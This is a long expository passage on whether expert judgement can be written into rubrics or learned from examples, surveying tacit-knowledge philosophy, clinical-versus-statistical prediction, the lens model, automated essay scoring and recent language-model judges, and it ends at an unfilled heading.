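Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, deny that Ryle's two kinds of knowledge are fundamentally different. In their view, people know how to do something if they know that a particular method is a way for them to do it, so someone who knows how to score a goal knows a fact about a way of kicking the ball.

A spectator might know the same fact as the player and still be unable to score. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, calls this the sufficiency problem. Stanley and Williamson reply that the player grasps the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly the way someone who can act on it does. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this cannot solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the whole proposal seriously.

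Intellectualists can also answer Ryle's regress by saying that knowledge of a fact guides action directly, without any earlier act of considering the fact, so the regress never starts. Tanney objects that this does not explain why the knowledge guides the action well instead of badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* shows that philosophers also disagree about what Ryle's argument was.

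Whether skill consists of knowing facts matters little for rubrics. If Stanley and Williamson are right that it does, an expert examiner's skill consists of knowing facts about how to mark. But a newcomer could read those facts in a rubric without grasping them in the practical way that good marking requires, and would still mark badly. So even if an expert's knowledge is factual, it may still be hard to pass on in writing.

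### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins makes an objection with more practical consequences. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he argues that people use the word "tacit" for three different things:

- Relational tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. Somebody could describe it but has not, perhaps because it is a secret or because the expert does not realise that others lack it.
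- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. Cyclists cannot describe how they balance, but scientists could in principle work it out.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the knowledge of how to speak a language naturally. People acquire it by taking part, and Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit.

A dietitian may know what clients do with advice about fasting but never have put it into words, in which case a good interviewer could get it into a rubric. The fire commander's ability to recognise steam and heat waves is at least partly somatic. A dietitian needs collective knowledge to decide how much caution is enough in advice to a stranger, since that depends on what the profession and its clients currently expect.

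Polanyi's favourite examples, such as cycling and recognising faces, depend largely on the body, so they are a poor guide to how experts evaluate written work. An expert's standard for written work may be partly unsaid and partly collective, meaning that it rests on the shared expectations of a community. A patient rubric writer could write down the unsaid part but not the collective part. A language model might still capture some of the collective part, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text produced by communities and could have absorbed some of their expectations without anybody stating them.

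### MYCIN against the specialists

If skill cannot be reduced to rules, a program made of rules should do worse than specialists. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers tested in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections by applying rules based on the judgements of experienced clinicians. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which the organism responsible was not yet known.

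A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases, and the researchers prepared a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student all prescribed from these summaries. The treatment that each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. The researchers sent the prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, to eight outside specialists who did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. These specialists first wrote their own recommendation for each case, then classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

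| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
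| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and ten cases are too few to rank them. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of them had, but the other four had added a second drug and classed MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

Still, the result contradicts Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who wrote that expert systems are never as good as experts. They granted that MYCIN performed impressively in its narrow area, but Dreyfus (1998) said in a lecture that MYCIN succeeded only because its task did not require common sense. That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that rules can be enough for some expert work and doesn't specify which.

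A defender of Polanyi could add that people had already done the perceptual part. Before MYCIN began, somebody had examined each patient, noticed the rash or the stiff neck, and put it into words. The physicians in the study worked from the same summaries, so the comparison was fair, but it excluded anything they might have noticed at the bedside. MYCIN also only chose treatments, and the eight specialists assessed them holistically, without a rubric.

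Yu and colleagues attribute the program's success partly to its thoroughness. It always considered rare diseases and checked every risk factor. In one case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. Any specialist could state that rule but may not think of it when diagnosing a patient. A program with less knowledge than an expert can therefore do better by always applying the knowledge it has.

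### Incomplete rules and capable machines

These arguments suggest that written rules are incomplete, because applying a rubric takes an ability that the rubric cannot supply, and experts may rely on cues they cannot name. A machine might still judge as well as an expert, because it need not work only from written rules.

Polanyi came close to drawing that further conclusion. He rejected the assumption that mental processes consist of explicit steps that a computer could reproduce. But he also held that people would be right to deny thought to a machine even if it perfectly reproduced the outward behaviour of a mind, which leaves open whether a machine could do so. In 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus considered neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why these networks could not become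 expert in isolated fields such as chess, though they thought the practical problems were immense. Language models are neural networks, so the brothers' case against expert systems does not automatically apply to them.

An incomplete rubric can also work nearly as well as a complete one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, built a system that marks practice questions for the school-leaving examination in New South Wales, Australia. They accept that experienced teachers form an implicit view of an answer's reasoning before they apply any criteria, and that language models can capture this only to a limited extent. Their system gives a model the official syllabus, descriptions of each performance band and a glossary of words such as "explain", and the model writes criteria for each question before it marks. In a preliminary evaluation, its marks were comparable to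 those of human tutors. Either the knowledge missing from the documents mattered little for these questions, or the model had already learned it in training.

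## The view that expert judgement is a simple weighting of cues plus noise

Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers believed that the part of a verdict an expert cannot explain is skill. From the 1950s, some American psychologists gathered evidence that much of it is inconsistency. They found that a weighted sum of a few cues reproduces most of the verdicts of clinicians, admissions officers and stockbrokers, even though these experts feel that they are reading complex patterns in a case. The weighted sum also often predicts outcomes better than the experts do.

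### Formulas against professionals

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, started the argument with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed studies comparing two ways of using information about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the information and reaches a verdict, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. In nearly every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the professionals.

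*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a typical example. The psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of their graduate students on a five-point scale. A formula using each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college correlated 0.38 with these ratings. The admissions committee's judgements correlated only 0.19, though that comparison covered just 23 of the students. One dean dismissed both figures, writing that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the remaining variation, when a young person's career may depend largely on chance.

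In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with professionals at predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw a stronger conclusion than these figures require. They argue that experts would sometimes do better to rely on a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate, though they grant that finding the formula takes expertise.

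### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared cues to a lens through which a person sees something hidden. An admissions tutor cannot see how well an applicant will do, only cues such as grades and references. The cues are related to the outcome on one side and to the tutor's verdict on the other, and the lens model measures both relations. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, uses this version of its equation:

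$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All the terms are correlations:

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts those verdicts.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcome does.
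- $C$ is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling pattern.

The weighted sum that best predicts the judge's verdicts is a linear model of the judge. If it replaces the judge, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears, so its accuracy is

$$r_m = G\,R_e$$

Replacing a judge with a weighted sum of cues removes the judge's inconsistency, along with any skill that the sum cannot express. This improves accuracy when the inconsistency lowered accuracy more than the skill raised it.

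Suppose a tutor rates eight applicants out of 10 from two cues, and all eight later sit the same exam. The numbers are invented:

| Applicant | Grades | Reference | Tutor's rating | Linear model of the tutor | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Strong | 9 | 8 | 75 |
| 2 | High | Strong | 7 | 8 | 65 |
| 3 | High | Weak | 7 | 6 | 55 |
| 4 | High | Weak | 5 | 6 | 65 |
| 5 | Low | Strong | 5 | 4 | 65 |
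| 6 | Low | Strong | 3 | 4 | 55 |
| 7 | Low | Weak | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 8 | Low | Weak | 1 | 2 | 55 |

Applicants 1 and 2 match on grades and reference, but the tutor rates them two points apart, and does the same with every other matching pair. The linear model starts at 2 and adds 4 for high grades and 2 for a strong reference, so it gives matching applicants the same rating. Its weights come from the tutor's ratings, not the exam.

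The tutor's ratings correlate 0.71 with the exam marks, and the linear model's ratings correlate 0.77. $G$ is 0.949, $R_e$ is 0.816, $R_s$ is 0.913 and $C$ is zero, because the tutor favours the better applicant in two of the pairs and the worse one in the other two. The tutor's distinctions within pairs therefore don't help predict the marks, and the linear model is more accurate because it omits them.

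If the exam marks of applicants 3 and 4 are swapped, and those of 7 and 8, the tutor's ratings stay the same, but the higher rating in every pair now goes to the applicant who does better in the exam. This could be because the tutor noticed something in the references that "strong" and "weak" do not record. The tutor's accuracy rises to 0.94, while the linear model's stays at 0.77. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell which of these two tutors had given them.

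### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on a task that seemed to favour experts. Meehl had collected the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Roughly half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Each profile consisted of 11 scores, and clinicians widely believed that the meaning of the scores lay in their pattern and that simply adding them up would therefore work badly.

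For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He then compared the model and the ratings with the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

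The gain was small, though, with accuracy averaging 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. With the averages Goldberg reports, the first term of the lens equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. Since $C$ averaged 0.08, the psychologists detected a little that the weighted sums missed, but inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this added. A formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

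Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of them 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models now outperformed the officers they were built to imitate, so the result of the comparison can depend on how a statistician prepares the cues. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

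### Kinds of noise

Averaging the verdicts of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, and a linear model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A distinction that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein draw in *Noise* (2021) helps to explain why. They divide noise into three kinds:

- Level noise comes from differences in overall severity, as when one examiner marks everybody lower than another does.
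- Stable pattern noise comes from lasting personal reactions to particular kinds of case. One dietitian may always be harsh about fasting and another about supplements.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might mark the same essay differently before and after lunch.

If each is measured as a standard deviation, their squares add up:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

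A linear model of one examiner removes the occasion noise but keeps that examiner's severity and personal weighting of the cues. Averaging many examiners reduces all three. (Goldberg's psychologists had to give ratings that fitted a fixed distribution, so they could not differ in severity.) But averaging requires every expert to judge every case, whereas a linear model needs no more judgements from the expert once it is built.

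### How little the weights matter

Goldberg believed that a linear model captures a judge's sound policy and strips away the noise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by asking whether the judge's weights were any better than random ones. They chose weights at random, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome in the five studies that Dawes reports:

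| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
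| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than both. So the judges' weights contained little expertise beyond whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, and the linear models succeeded mostly because they were consistent.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If one examiner counts argument twice as heavily as style and another does the reverse, their totals will correlate 0.80 even if argument and style are unrelated. Weights fitted to one set of cases also partly reflect chance features of that set. Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), therefore expects equal weights to predict new cases about as well as weights fitted to old ones.

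One of Dawes's formulas predicts how happy a couple are by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love. One woman in a later study decided to divorce after seeing her totals. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples how happy they are before they start counting.

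### Seeing the cues and adding them up

Somebody still has to choose the cues and recognise them in each case, and Dawes is emphatic that expertise lies in doing this. People, and experts especially, are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. Dawes cites the chess masters studied by de Groot and by Chase and Simon, whose advantage lay in how they saw the board.

The most direct evidence is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a lymphatic cancer that was then often fatal. They recorded a set of features for each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. In some of the correlations, higher severity even went with longer survival. But a formula that combined the features the doctors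 had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant information without making good use of it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the doctors were rating severity, while the formula's weights were chosen to predict survival.

Sadler's essay marker trusts the overall verdict over the separate scores, but Einhorn's doctors would have done better to rely on their separate observations. Einhorn's result therefore places tacit knowledge in making the observations rather than in combining them. On this view, a hospital could use a formula to combine the observations but would still need a pathologist to make them, and neither Dawes nor Einhorn offers a way to automate that part.

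### Does a good fit show simple thinking?

In *Data integration in legal evaluations*, Faust (1989) concludes that clinicians' belief in their own complex pattern-reading is largely an illusion, partly because simple linear models can usually duplicate their verdicts. A weighted sum can duplicate verdicts, however, without resembling the way anyone reached them. The last row of Dawes's table shows how easily this happens. The experimenters, Yntema and Torgerson, gave each ellipse a value using the formula

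$$ij + jk + ik$$

where $i$, $j$ and $k$ stand for its size, shape and greyness. No feature counts on its own here, only in combination with another. Yet simply adding up the three features correlates 0.97 with the correct values, because an increase in any of them raises the total. Had the formula been a person, a psychologist might have concluded from that correlation that the person was adding.

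Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) ran a more revealing test for pattern-reading by varying the cues systematically. They asked radiologists to use X-ray signs to rate 96 stomach ulcers on a seven-point scale from definitely malignant to definitely benign. According to an account on the website Farnam Street, the researchers showed each ulcer twice without telling the doctors. The radiologists often interpreted one sign in the light of another, but this affected their verdicts only slightly overall. A weighted sum of the separate signs predicted most of the variation in their verdicts.

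Slovic then used the same method on two stockbrokers and came to doubt that conclusion. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), the brokers rated 128 imaginary companies, each described by 11 features that were either high or low, or rising or falling. Features taken separately accounted for 72% of the variation in one broker's ratings and 80% in the other's, while combinations of features accounted for only 7% and 5%. But those percentages are based on squared effects, so a combination that shifts a rating a third as much as a single feature does accounts for only a ninth as much of the variation. When Slovic compared the effects without squaring them, combinations made up 27% of the total for the first broker and 19% for the second.

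The first broker could also explain the combinations. He preferred a high dividend when a company's profit margin was falling, because the income made up for poor prospects. When the margin was rising, he preferred a low dividend, because a growing company should be reinvesting its money. A linear model with one fixed weight for dividends would be wrong about one of these two kinds of company, even if it fitted his ratings well on average. He gave this explanation after seeing a graph of his own ratings, so Nisbett and Wilson might suspect that he made it up afterwards. But two other combinations affected both brokers' ratings in almost the same way, which would be unlikely if they were noise.

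The two brokers' overall ratings correlated at only 0.32, although one had recruited the other as someone who thought about stocks much as he did. This suggests that experts can read cues as patterns and still disagree widely.

Other researchers also came to suspect that the early work had accepted linear models too readily. Birnbaum (1976) writes that it relied on correlations between model and data that seemed large. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of the psychologists' ratings that Meehl had collected, reports that formulas fit better when they also include the spread of a patient's scores. The evidence that experts think simply is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are inconsistent, and a model judge that only adds up cues could miss some of what experts do.

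### Rare facts that override the formula

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, because a broken leg will keep the professor from going and is too rare for a statistician to have included.

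Professionals too often decide that a case is an exception to the formula. In several of the studies that Meehl reviewed, clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, yet predicted no better than it did. Dawes tells of a hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer.

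Evaluators of written work may have more reason to override a formula. A dangerous sentence in an otherwise sound reply about diet is a "broken leg", a rare fact that should overrule the formula's score. A rubric can cover some of these cases, for example by failing any reply that recommends a lethal dose, but it cannot list them all, just as a mark scheme cannot list every valid answer a GCSE pupil might give.

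### When the verdict is the only standard

In all these studies, the verdict could be checked against an outcome that was independent of the people whose judgement was being tested. That outcome was not always a plain fact. Goldberg's was a diagnosis, and the Oregon outcome was the faculty's overall opinion of each student, so in both studies the formula was partly predicting other professionals' judgement. With an essay or a piece of dietary advice, the expert's verdict is often the only standard available, so any difference between a formula and the expert counts as an error by the formula.

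Noise also becomes harder to identify. Without the exam marks, nobody could tell whether the admissions tutor's two-point differences reflected insight or whim. Researchers can partly identify noise by showing experts the same case twice, as they did with the radiologists, because a difference that does not recur is probably noise. They can also use a panel's average verdict as the outcome, though the panel may be widely split, as physicians often are about medical answers.

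A panel can also agree and be wrong. At American corn shows in the early twentieth century, judges awarded prizes to ears of corn for their looks. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, compared the features of seed ears with the crops grown from them. Length, weight, the number of rows and most other visible features did not help predict yield, and Love and Wentz concluded that a show judge could not pick the high-yielding ears by eye. The corn expert Perry Holden, who had promoted a scorecard for such shows, faced similar trouble. He changed the scorecard's weights and complained that the judges did not follow it faithfully.

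Dawes credits Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, with proposing in 1923 that a linear model could reveal "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists took up the idea 32 years later. Such a model would have shown which features earned prizes, and using it would have made the awards more consistent. But it would also have reproduced the judges' mistakes about which features mattered, and only harvest results could have revealed those mistakes.

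Separating the cues from the weights can still help when there is no outcome to check judgements against. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new type of bullet, opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries, and each side brought its own ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and the experts to rate bullets on each of those aims. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury, and both sides accepted it. Most of the benefit came from asking each group only about what it knew, since Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both counts, so any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight.

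### When intuition deserves trust

By the 1980s some psychologists thought that distrust of intuition had gone too far. Hammond (1986) complained that Tversky and Kahneman spoke of keeping what was useful and valid in intuitive judgement but never said what that was. Kahneman gave a fuller answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with Gary Klein, whose studies of fire commanders had seemed to show intuition at its best. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree but largely agreed.

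Kahneman and Klein agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters meet both conditions, since fires follow physical laws and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics decades ahead do not, because there is little regularity for them to learn. A professional may meet the conditions for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had the chance to learn the relevant cues.

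Evaluators differ in the feedback they get. A dietitian sees some clients again and learns, slowly and incompletely, what they did with the advice. An examiner almost never finds out what became of a pupil and learns instead from a leading examiner's marks. That feedback is prompt and clear enough to make examiners consistent with one another, but, as at a corn show, they have no way to discover a mistake that the leading examiner shares.

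## The view that a standard can be learned from examples without being stated

An examiner can mark a thousand essays without being able to explain what makes an essay good. If those marks follow a standard, software that learns to predict them might learn the standard too, even though nobody has written it down. The linear models that Goldberg and Dawes described learned from experts' verdicts, but people had to choose the cues and record them for every case. Supporters of learning from examples expect software to choose and record the cues itself.

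David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) describes the paradox that people perform many tasks easily without knowing the rules they follow, which leaves programmers with no rules to code. Machine learning offers a way round this because software can infer what solved examples have in common. Autor doubted how far this would go, because a program that has seen thousands of pictures of chairs learns what chairs look like, whereas people also consider whether they could sit on the object. Expert evaluators similarly consider what a piece of work will do when somebody relies on it.

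Strong evidence for machine learning soon came from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. But every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo could learn from the results that a move experts liked was bad. Software that learns only from experts' marks has no such results to check the marks against.

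### Page's essay grader

The longest test of the idea is the machine scoring of essays, which began in 1964 at the University of Connecticut. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, the educational psychologist Ellis Page distinguishes "trins", the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, from "proxes", the proxies a computer can measure in their place. Apt word choice, for example, is a trin. Computers of the time could not measure it, but they could calculate the proportion of an essay's words that were missing from a list of common words, which is a prox.

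For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American school pupils. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes in each. Page then used multiple regression to find the weighted sum of the proxes that best predicted the teachers' marks, as Goldberg later did with psychologists' ratings:

$$\text{predicted mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

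Here $x_1$ to $x_{30}$ are the proxes and $b_0$ to $b_{30}$ are the fitted numbers. The computer counted every prox, so nobody had to look for cues in the essays.

Of the proxes, variation in word length correlated most closely with the marks (0.53), followed by average word length (0.51). Commas correlated 0.34 with the marks, and apostrophes −0.23. No teacher would list commas as a criterion, but pupils who write well tend to use more of them. All 30 proxes together correlated 0.71 with the marks, and Page's team raised this to 0.77 in 1967.

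Because fitted weights partly reflect chance, Page also fitted weights to 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the program, without saying which was the program. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and none of the five judges stood out.

Page asked 32 English teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. After he allowed for the teachers' inconsistency, the program's correlation with their ratings was 0.78 for creativity, the trait on which critics had expected it to fail. The correlation was also 0.78 for ideas, and it was 0.69 for mechanics such as spelling. It was lowest for organisation, at 0.64, unsurprisingly, since the program largely ignored word order. Such a program can give high marks to nonsense, but few of the pupils wrote nonsense.

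Page was still working on the system thirty years later. Education Week (1995) reports that he fitted a version to 1,014 essays from an examination that 33 American states used to license teachers. Length was one of the proxes because raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

### From e-rater to language models

ETS's e-rater, which came into use in the late 1990s, kept the regression but measured features closer to what a reader notices, such as sentence structure, how the argument is organised, and vocabulary specific to the topic. Jill Burstein and colleagues reported in 1998 that its scores were within one point of a human rater's for 87% to 94% of essays, depending on the question. That is a lenient measure, because the scale has only six points and most essays score near the middle.

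Later systems no longer needed people to design the features. In 2016 Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng trained a neural network that processed essays word by word and adjusted its internal features to match human scores. On a widely used collection of school essays, its agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.76. The method has since spread to other fields, including medicine, where PrecepTron is an automated judge fine-tuned for clinical work.

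A large language model can mark an essay from a rubric alone, with no scored examples. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three such judges on essays by learners of English. The judges matched the human raters' level exactly on 14%, 15% and 30% of the criteria, while an individual rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, a language model fine-tuned to choose among permitted answers, reached 47% or 51%, depending on how the researchers posed the question.

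Exact matching is a harsh measure here because nearly half of the raters' averages fell halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. The Decider's lead may also come partly from other features of its training, and it did worse than all three prompted judges at rating whole conversations. Still, its result on the essays suggests that whatever the prompted judges missed did not require a human reader.

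Part of the gap between the prompted judges and the raters may have been a constant difference in severity. On six of the seven sets of work that raters had scored on a scale, the judges all gave lower levels on average than the raters. Developers could correct such a difference with a modest number of scored examples, which would teach the judge only where these raters draw the line between one level and the next.

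Other prompted judges have done better, including Xu and colleagues' marking system. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) report that their writing assessor's scores align well with experts', although one of their two checks involved only two experts.

### Comparing scripts instead of scoring them

A mark reflects both how good the marker thinks an essay is and where that marker sets the grade boundaries. Comparative judgement removes the need for boundaries. Each judge chooses the better of two essays without a rubric, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale.

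The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the model in 1927. He assumed that the quality a person perceives in an object varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a fixed value $v$. A judge prefers script A whenever its perceived quality happens to be higher than B's. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of this is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

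where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the perceived quality of both scripts varies. The scale has no natural unit, so $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ can be set to 1, and the distance between two scripts is then whatever value of $x$ gives the observed proportion of wins.

Suppose judges compare each pair of three scripts 20 times:

| Pair | Wins for the first script | Distance implied by this pair | Distance on the final scale | Wins the final scale predicts |
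|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 13.6 |
| B and C | 15 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 14.6 |
| A and C | 17 of 20 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 17.2 |

The implied distances are slightly inconsistent, since 0.52 and 0.67 add up to 1.19, not 1.04. Thurstone's method resolves this by scoring each script as its average distance from all three scripts, counting its distance from itself as zero. A scores (0 + 0.52 + 1.04)/3, or 0.52, B scores 0.05 and C scores −0.57. The scale places B slightly nearer to A than to C, though no judge has said why.

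The model estimates the distance between two scripts from how often judges disagree about them. If script A had won all 20 comparisons with script B, the implied distance would be infinite. The method therefore depends on some of the inconsistency that the psychologists in the previous section wanted to remove.

Markers find comparison easier partly because they do not have to remember a standard. The psychologist David Laming argued in *Human Judgment* (2004) that people never judge anything in isolation, so a marker who scores one essay is comparing it with others, such as the last few in the pile. Comparative judgement controls which scripts are compared. It also removes differences in severity, since a harsh marker is harsh to both scripts, but a marker who overvalues fluent prose will still prefer the more fluent script.

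Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, found evidence that experts agree more on order than on grades. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management to sort short research pitches into four grades. Agreement on the exact grade was barely above chance (kappa 0.05). Agreement was higher, but still low, on a measure that takes the order of the grades into account (0.31).

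Claims for the method's reliability have been much higher. Alastair Pollitt reported a coefficient of 0.96 for essays by children aged 9 to 11, where 1 would mean that error accounted for none of the spread in the scripts' values. After the first rounds, the software in Pollitt's adaptive version pairs scripts whose values look similar, because those comparisons should be the most informative. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment objected in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient. In Bramley's simulations, it could be high even when the judges chose at random. A script that wins by chance is then paired with others that won by chance, and whichever wins again moves further up, so the values spread out even without any real difference between the scripts.

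San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability coefficient of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. At 12 comparisons per script, a thousand scripts would need 6,000 comparisons, since each comparison counts for two scripts, and a judge would have to read both scripts each time. Comparative judgement can be reliable, but it takes more work than the early figures implied.

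### Learning from what journals published

Gong and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model could learn a field's standard from its past decisions. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers of prestige, took articles from them, and reduced each article to a pitch containing its research question and theory but not its methods, results or authors. They fine-tuned language models on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, and then tested them on 120 pitches from newer articles, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

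| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models of March 2026, given criteria written by experts (average) | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members (average) | 36.2% |
| A model trained to reason in words before answering | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on past decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned model was right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues conclude that the publication record contains what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and that fine-tuning extracts it. They take the reasoning model's poor result as a sign that such judgement is hard to put into words, though they tried only one way of training a model to reason.

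The comparison with the editors is only weak evidence against their judgement. The fine-tuned models had practised on thousands of examples of this exact task. The editors had to guess where an article had appeared without seeing its methods or results, which the journals had seen when they accepted it. A model could also do well by learning which topics prestigious journals favour. The record clearly contains a pattern that models can learn, but it is less clear that the pattern is a standard of quality, and Gong and colleagues themselves call a journal's tier a proxy.

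The models needed the examples less when choosing the better of two pitches. GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the higher tier in 76.0% of 300 pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. Like the editors, it could often tell which of two pitches was better without having learned where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

### Scoring research skill by its results

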